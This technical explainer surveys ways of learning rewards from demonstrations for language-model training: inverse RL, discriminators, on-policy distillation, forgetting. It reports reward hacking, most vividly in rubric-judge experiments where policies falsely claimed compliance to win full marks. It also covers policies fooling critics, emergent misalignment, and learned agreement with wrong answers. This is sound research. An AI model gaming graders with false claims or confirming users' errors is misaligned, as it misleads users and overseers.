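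### Why equal scores are not enough

Many different texts can get the same score. Suppose the demonstration scores 0.6 and the reward model adds a point for any apology. A poor summary that would have scored −0.4 then reaches 0.6 if it includes an apology, and RCfD gives it the same reward as an exact copy of the demonstration. Matching the demonstration's score limits how much the policy can gain from the exploit, but doesn't remove the exploit. If the policy's best summary without an exploit scores 0.2, using one might even be the easiest way to gain the missing 0.4 points. Matching a second property, such as length, rules out some of these texts, but doesn't constrain the properties that aren't measured.

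RCfD also stops the policy from scoring higher than the demonstrator under the reward model. In the Reddit experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, a policy beat the human summaries 61% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.45 points. RCfD would deduct 0.2 for that lead and pull the policy back towards a tie. The policy could still improve in ways the reward model doesn't measure, but RCfD would not reward those improvements.

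RCfD needs a demonstration for every training prompt, so it could not have used the prompts in InstructGPT's online stage, about 31,000 in all, which had none. For such prompts, Rita and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what a demonstration would have scored.

### Learning the reward from the demonstrations

RCfD needs a reward model to begin with. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the demonstrations, by looking for one under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible. The adversarial version, called adversarial imitation, repeats three steps:

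1. The policy writes responses to the same prompts that the experts answered.
2. A second model, the discriminator, trains to tell the experts' responses from the policy's.
3. The policy trains with PPO or GRPO to write responses that the discriminator takes for an expert's.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, show what this optimises. Let $D(x,y)$ be the probability that the discriminator assigns to a response being an expert's. If it sees equal numbers of both kinds and learns perfectly, then

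$$D(x,y) = \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

When the second expression is the reward, the policy's average reward is the negative of its reverse KL divergence from the experts. The discriminator estimates the ratio from examples, so the method doesn't need the experts' probabilities, which are unavailable.

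In the earlier example, experts end half their summaries with a question and the policy ends 90% of its summaries with one. The reward for a question is $\log(0.5/0.9)$, or −0.59, and the reward for any other ending is $\log(0.5/0.1)$, or 1.61. The policy's average reward is −0.37, the negative of the reverse KL. Once the policy also ends half its summaries with a question, both rewards are zero.

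An ordinary reward model adds the same point for an apology however often the policy apologises. A discriminator that is retrained as the policy changes lowers the reward as apologies become too common. If experts apologise in 1% of summaries and the policy in 60%, each apology gets a reward of −4.1.

### How this differs from supervised fine-tuning

In Li, Li and colleagues (2024), *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, the goal is at first the same as in supervised fine-tuning. But the policy must also be the optimum for some reward $r$ under a KL penalty, which is the reweighted reference model $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The log-probability of a demonstration is then

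$$\log \pi_r(y_E \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_E \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y_E)}{\beta} - \log Z_r(x)$$

Differentiating with respect to the reward model's weights, $\phi$, gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the scores of the demonstrations. The second term comes from $\log Z_r$ and lowers the scores of the policy's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning has no term that does this for complete responses from the policy, so the policy never learns from the mistakes it makes when continuing its own text.

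If the reward could take any form, the best solution would again be an exact copy of the demonstrations. The difference therefore depends on limiting the reward. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three equally probable responses, of which only the third appears in the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning gives it all the probability. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, inverse reinforcement learning gives it

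$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2 + e^{R/\beta}}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is 79%, leaving about 11% for each of the others. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it would be almost 100%.

Li and colleagues tested an explicit reward model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored higher than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, but they scored both with the same reward model they had used to select the 10,000 demonstrations. To save computation, they ran only one round, training the reward model first and then the policy, so the reward model wasn't updated as the policy changed.

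A version that needs less compute replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does, and treats each demonstration as preferred to one of the policy's own responses. This raised the score of an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on six standard tests from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN, an earlier special case of this method that generates new responses less often, reached 61.02%. Contrasting demonstrations with the policy's own text seems to help modestly, but generating that text more often made almost no difference.

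### When the discriminator learns who wrote the text

A discriminator only has to tell two sources apart, and the easiest clue may have nothing to do with quality. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and the policy is a much smaller model, formatting or a verb that GPT-4 overuses might be enough to distinguish them. The policy is then rewarded for copying those features. Sun and van der Schaar identify this as a cause of reward hacking, and note that it gets worse as the policy approaches the demonstrations in quality, because most of the remaining differences are then stylistic.

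To fix this, they leave the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training. They fine-tune the initial model $\pi_0$ on the demonstrations to get $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, then train the discriminator to tell the two models' outputs apart. Both models come from the same network, so the differences should mostly reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning.

They tested the resulting reward by sampling several responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest score. GPT-4 compared the selected responses with those of the fine-tuned model alone and with those selected by a reward model trained on human preferences:

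| Task and opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, fine-tuned model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, preference reward model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness, fine-tuned model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, preference reward model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward learned without comparisons was therefore about as useful for selection as one learned from them. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

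Selection optimises a reward much less strongly than online training does. A perfect discriminator of this kind would score a response at $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, and this reward stays fixed as the policy changes. Suppose 50% of the initial model's summaries are in the first person, compared with 70% of the fine-tuned model's and 90% of the demonstrations. Training with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model raises the share to 84% at $\beta = 1$, closer to the demonstrations. At $\beta = 0.2$ it reaches 99%, because first-person summaries still score higher after the policy has passed the experts' share.

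### Reasoning without an answer checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) later applied the full adversarial loop to reasoning by training one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons and gives an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and, in the mathematics runs, 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The reward is learned throughout. For comparison, the last column gives the results of training with a verifiable reward:

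| Task and policy size | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, win rate against human poets, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The mathematics results probably overstate how well the method can replace a checker. The expert's text on these problems was only the reference answer, so a critic that reads both answers can check whether they match. Poetry is a harder test because it has no correct answer. With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy won four times as often as the fine-tuned model on poetry but still lost most comparisons.

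Cai and colleagues found that the policy exploited the critic by cycling through ways to fool it, returning to an old one once the critic could no longer detect it. To prevent this, they drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all earlier answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 updates, and the critic eventually labelled every pair a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the store reached 35.4% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although quality improved overall.

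Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of style more directly. Their critic's good examples include the policy's own reasoning whenever it reaches the expert's answer, and its bad examples include expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted, so style alone can't separate the two groups. However, comparing final answers is a simple form of checking, so the method is easiest to apply where a verifiable reward would also work.

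The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but only when using the best of three versions for each combination. The versions differ in how often the critic scores the reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy with one score at the end and 38.4% with a score for every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. In some runs, especially those with frequent scores, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

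Using the critic from the 38.4% run to pick the best of 16 answers from that run's policy raised accuracy to 55.7%. So a reward can be good enough to rank a policy's answers even when it is a poor target for training.

### A reward built from named features

A discriminator that reads the whole text can use any clue in it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, give theirs only eight numbers per response: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of several topics, and length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. They retrain it on the policy's recent responses as training proceeds.

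The squared terms allow the reward to peak at a moderate value, as RCfD's does. For example, a reward of $0.2\,\ell - 0.0025\,\ell^2$ for a response of $\ell$ tokens is highest at 40 tokens and falls on either side. A reward linear in length would have no such peak, whether it favoured long responses or short ones.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children. The table gives win rates against the original model, excluding ties, with another language model as the judge:

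| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with demonstrations as winners | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the learned reward | 85.8% |
| Learned reward without fine-tuning | 72.1% |

Maximising the two ratings made the fine-tuned policy worse, but a learned reward that used the same ratings to recognise the demonstrations improved it. This supports aiming for the demonstrations' level instead of the highest score, though the learned reward also had information about length and topic. The last row shows that the learned reward did not replace supervised fine-tuning. Wiliński and colleagues state that limiting the features does not prevent over-optimisation. Two texts with the same eight feature values get the same reward, so the policy can still change everything else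 about its writing.

### Combining the learned reward with human preferences

According to Wiliński and colleagues, the VARL method adds a discriminator's score to a verifiable reward to preserve properties of the demonstrations and reduce exploitation of the checker. Another method, AIHF, learns from demonstrations and human preferences together.

Adding a perfect discriminator's reward, with weight $\beta$, to an ordinary reward model's score would give the objective

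$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$$

This is the standard KL-penalised objective, except that it measures the policy's distance from the experts instead of from a model that imitates them imperfectly. It is just as sensitive to $\beta$, so a small value would still let the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

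## When demonstrations cause drift or reward hacking

Demonstrations can teach a policy how to exploit its reward, and training on them can itself cause drift. Staying near them is therefore not always safe, although the methods so far are based on the assumption that it is.

### Fine-tuning on answers written for the judge

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer open-ended questions about health and science. No program can check such answers, so each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. One criterion for a question about water, for example, was that the answer should state that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A language-model judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was

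$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights.

The demonstrations came from a larger model, which saw each rubric and had instructions to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. The team, from Meta and New York University, fine-tuned a smaller model on these responses without showing it the rubrics. They then trained it with GRPO against the judge. A second policy went through the same online training, but on-policy distillation replaced supervised fine-tuning as its preparation. Here are the results on science questions after 600 online updates:

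| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

A keyword search flagged responses that mentioned the rubric or contained assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The fine-tuned policy's response included a claim to have given the full derivation in at least 7,000 words, and the judge gave full marks for the claim. For the regrading, the same judge had to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

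By this stage, the reward could do little to correct the habit. On 41.2% of prompts, all eight of the fine-tuned policy's responses got full marks, so GRPO had no signal for favouring one over another, apart from any length penalty.

Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's responses claimed compliance, that fine-tuning passed this habit on, and that online training reinforced such claims whenever they fooled the judge. This is plausible because online training can reinforce only what the policy samples. If a policy makes such claims in 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one, but if it makes them once in a million responses, they will hardly ever appear.

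Better instructions to the teacher did not solve the problem. In another run, the teacher had to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no instruction to maximise its score. The fine-tuned policy still learned to write outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" instead of giving one. After 896 updates, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

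### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at every point in that response. The student then learns to match them. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $z$ for the extra information it sees, here the rubric, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x,z,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

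Unlike copying stored text, this method computes the teacher's probabilities on the student's own text, so they can show how to recover from mistakes that stored responses don't contain, such as opening the beach summary with "My girlfriend and I".

Second, the teacher gives a distribution over next tokens instead of a single token. Suppose that after "I have a date tomorrow", the teacher gives "but" 60%, "and" 30% and "so" 10%, while the student gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Distillation pushes the three logits by +0.5, −0.5 and 0, and stops once the student matches the teacher. If a stored response continues with "but", supervised fine-tuning pushes them by +0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, and continues until "but" has all the probability. With many stored responses to the same prompt, the pushes would average out, but Wang and colleagues used four per prompt.

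Neither difference is guaranteed to prevent reward hacking. The distillation teacher also had access to the rubric, so it could have encouraged the student to claim compliance at the end of its answer.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The two preparations differ in who wrote the text and in whether the targets were single tokens or distributions, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Training on the teacher's full distributions over stored text would help separate these two effects. The analysis of flagged responses also leaves out policies that went straight to online training. It therefore can't show whether fine-tuning introduced the exploit or distillation removed one that would have appeared anyway.

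The keyword search looked for exploits seen in the fine-tuned policy, so it could have missed different ones in the distilled policy. In a separate test that partly addresses this, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to a set of held-out questions, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims. On science, the distilled 3-billion-parameter policy scored 0.735 and the fine-tuned one 0.682. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.829 and 0.815. The distilled policies still scored higher, but by much less than in the first table, so fine-tuning on teacher responses doesn't always cause exploitation on that scale.

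Whether choosing better demonstrations helps depends on how they are chosen. On health questions, the team fine-tuned models on either the four highest-scoring or the four lowest-scoring of eight teacher responses per prompt. After 300 online updates, the resulting policies had similar scores. The judge used to select the responses also supplied the reward, so selection could not reliably remove responses that it scored too highly. A more direct test would be to delete every unsupported claim from the demonstrations before fine-tuning.

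### How far correct demonstrations can move a model

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks that the demonstrations don't cover, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this effect in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Across dozens of training settings, reinforcement learning left older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved the new skill.

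They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model answers "4" to a sum 60% of the time, "four" 20% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers in their existing proportions gives "4" 75% of the time and "four" 25% of the time, which is a KL of 0.22 from the original model. If the demonstrations always say "four", copying them also makes the model always correct, but moves it to a KL of 1.61.

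Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a correct-or-incorrect reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Real runs can move further than this. For example, a run that ended up always answering "4" would be at a KL of 0.51. The theorem is also less reassuring for a learned reward, because the closest policy with the top score might exploit the reward model.

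In a toy image-classification task, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. When the demonstrations in the toy task were the correct labels closest to the starting model's own predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends on which correct answers the model learns from.

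Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in larger models, again with verifiable rewards. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table gives percentage-point gains on the task used for training and average losses on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement:

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
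|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama on following instructions. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses still caused severe forgetting when the starting model generated all of them. There was little or no forgetting when the current model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. Text in the model's own style can therefore become off-policy as the model changes.

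KL predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 when it learned from its own responses, but only 28.9 points at a KL of 48.4 when it learned from the larger model's responses. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger KL often accompanied less forgetting on one dataset, based on only six measurements for each combination of model and task. So a small KL is useful evidence that a model has kept its older skills, but tests of those skills are better evidence.

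Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how a preference for "four" over "4" could damage other skills. In their simple classifier, each answer has several wordings, and the classifier outputs the wording with the highest score. Training on demonstrations that always use the same wording for one answer raises that wording's score. That wording can then outscore every wording of the correct answer on prompts from an earlier task. They prove that this causes errors on the earlier task when, among other conditions, the demonstrator's preferences are stronger for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning avoids these errors if it uses an exact reward for correctness and the classifier starts with no preference between wordings. A learned reward that favoured one wording would not meet the first condition.

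### Training settings and on-policy teachers

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the claim that off-policy text causes the forgetting in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On tool use, a gentler version of supervised fine-tuning gained 1.03 points less than the best-scoring version, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's older skills. They also revisited Llama's 38.5-point loss after training on general knowledge, and found that with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

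Others have found this remedy less successful. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model short of its target accuracy, even after more passes through the data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same trade-off and lowers the rate only on batches with high loss. The smaller batches may partly explain the difference, because they allow more updates in the same number of passes.

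On-policy distillation still had an advantage on one of the three tasks that Joshi and colleagues studied. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. When they allowed up to three points of forgetting, the two methods did about equally well on science and tool use, but on bar-exam questions SDFT gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3.

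An on-policy teacher can also make forgetting worse. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. They compared GRPO with a related form of self-distillation, whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation raised mathematics accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool use had dropped from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

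Self-distillation collapsed during the sequence of tasks when the teacher's weights followed the student's more closely. The teacher then learned the student's errors and passed them back at every token. The rubric experiments avoided this loop by using a separate, larger model as the teacher, but their good results don't show that on-policy distillation is safe over a long series of tasks.

### Less room for later improvement

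Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 passes through the data before reinforcement learning:

| Measure before reinforcement learning | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the demonstrations | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 accuracy, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra problems solved with several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |

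The model trained for 32 passes looked slightly better on single attempts than the one trained for fewer, but it gave reinforcement learning less variety to work with. Reinforcement learning then improved it much less, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

A similar pattern appeared with the rubric judge. On health questions, longer supervised fine-tuning before online training lowered the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but longer on-policy distillation did not. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the two methods' best results were about equal.

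Higher entropy doesn't guarantee more improvement. When Wang and colleagues sampled the teacher's responses at a higher temperature, the fine-tuned model had higher entropy, but its reward after 200 online updates was 0.709, compared with 0.711 at the normal temperature and 0.776 with on-policy distillation. Random variety in the demonstrations may do little to help the policy continue from its own text.

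The simplest remedy is to stop fine-tuning sooner. Ding and colleagues advise switching to reinforcement learning when the loss on held-out demonstrations levels off. Stopping sooner doesn't solve every problem, since Joshi and colleagues found that catastrophic forgetting began early in training. If fine-tuning has already gone too far, Liu and colleagues recommend averaging the model's weights with those of the base model, then restoring the original weights of the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. This method recovered much of the later improvement on mathematics and agent tasks, but they did not test it with a reward model trained on human preferences.

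Scores taken right after fine-tuning can also fail to show how well a demonstrated skill will last. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the fine-tuning data into pretraining. This hardly changed the loss right after fine-tuning, but the models forgot less when later trained on other data. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the later training was also supervised.

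### Habits copied from the demonstrator

Demonstrations can teach a model bad habits even when their answers are correct. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical answers that did not include any reasoning. The model copied the brevity of these answers along with their medical knowledge. Its average response length fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

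SDFT is the proposed remedy. The teacher reads the demonstration and has to answer in its own way, so its probabilities combine the expert's knowledge with the model's usual style. After SDFT on the same medical data, accuracy rose to 43.7%, and responses averaged 4,180 tokens. This training used no reward, so it tests what a model learns from demonstrations but not how it would behave under a flawed reward.

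On a tool-use task, a model solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them as the teacher, with a demonstration in the prompt. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. To test whether rewriting the demonstrations was enough, Shenfeld and colleagues stored the teacher's responses and trained the student on them. This worked better than training on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT, even when the student learned from the teacher's full distributions. Training on the student's own text therefore seems to help beyond learning from those distributions, at least for accuracy on this task.

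SDFT can itself introduce unwanted habits. Because the teacher is given a text, it sometimes begins with "Based on the text...", and the student learns to use the phrase although it is given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this. SDFT also took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning because the model was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt. *iSDFT* (2026) softens the target further by moving the student only part of the way towards the teacher.

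None of these remedies corrects a mistake that the teacher accepts. If the poster's summary of the beach trip omits that he has never been on a date, a model can rewrite the summary in its own style and still omit that fact.

### Prompts without demonstrations

Demonstrations cover only some of the prompts a model will receive. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested whether a small set of good responses could prevent bad behaviour on other prompts. Their experiments used supervised training without a reward.

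First, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. This also made its answers to unrelated questions worse, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn only the medical behaviour, so they added about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data made the model's general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour.

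A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the same examples gave a better balance. One likely reason is that a stored answer supplies only one token at each position, while the penalty preserves the model's whole original distribution over tokens. A more varied set of safety examples also worked better than the first set, so the choice of data partly caused the failure.

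In the second experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. Training improved the model's mathematics, but the model also began to confirm wrong answers, even when it could give the right answer if asked directly. It did this on questions about capital cities and medicine as well as mathematics.

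Adding examples in which the assistant corrected divisor mistakes prevented the problem on divisor questions, but adding corrections of mistakes about capital cities did not. The results varied considerably across six training runs, but a simpler experiment gave a similar result. The researchers taught a model to name colours in response to words from several categories, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category mostly restored the answer for that word alone, though adding five words from one category also helped with some others.

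Collecting demonstrations for more kinds of prompt would help, but experts can't cover everything. A KL penalty can apply to any prompt because it doesn't need an expert response, but its effect depends heavily on the reference model. Azarbal and colleagues used the model from before the harmful training as the reference. In the standard pipeline, the reference is a copy made after supervised fine-tuning. If the demonstrations taught that model to agree with wrong answers, the penalty would help preserve the fault.
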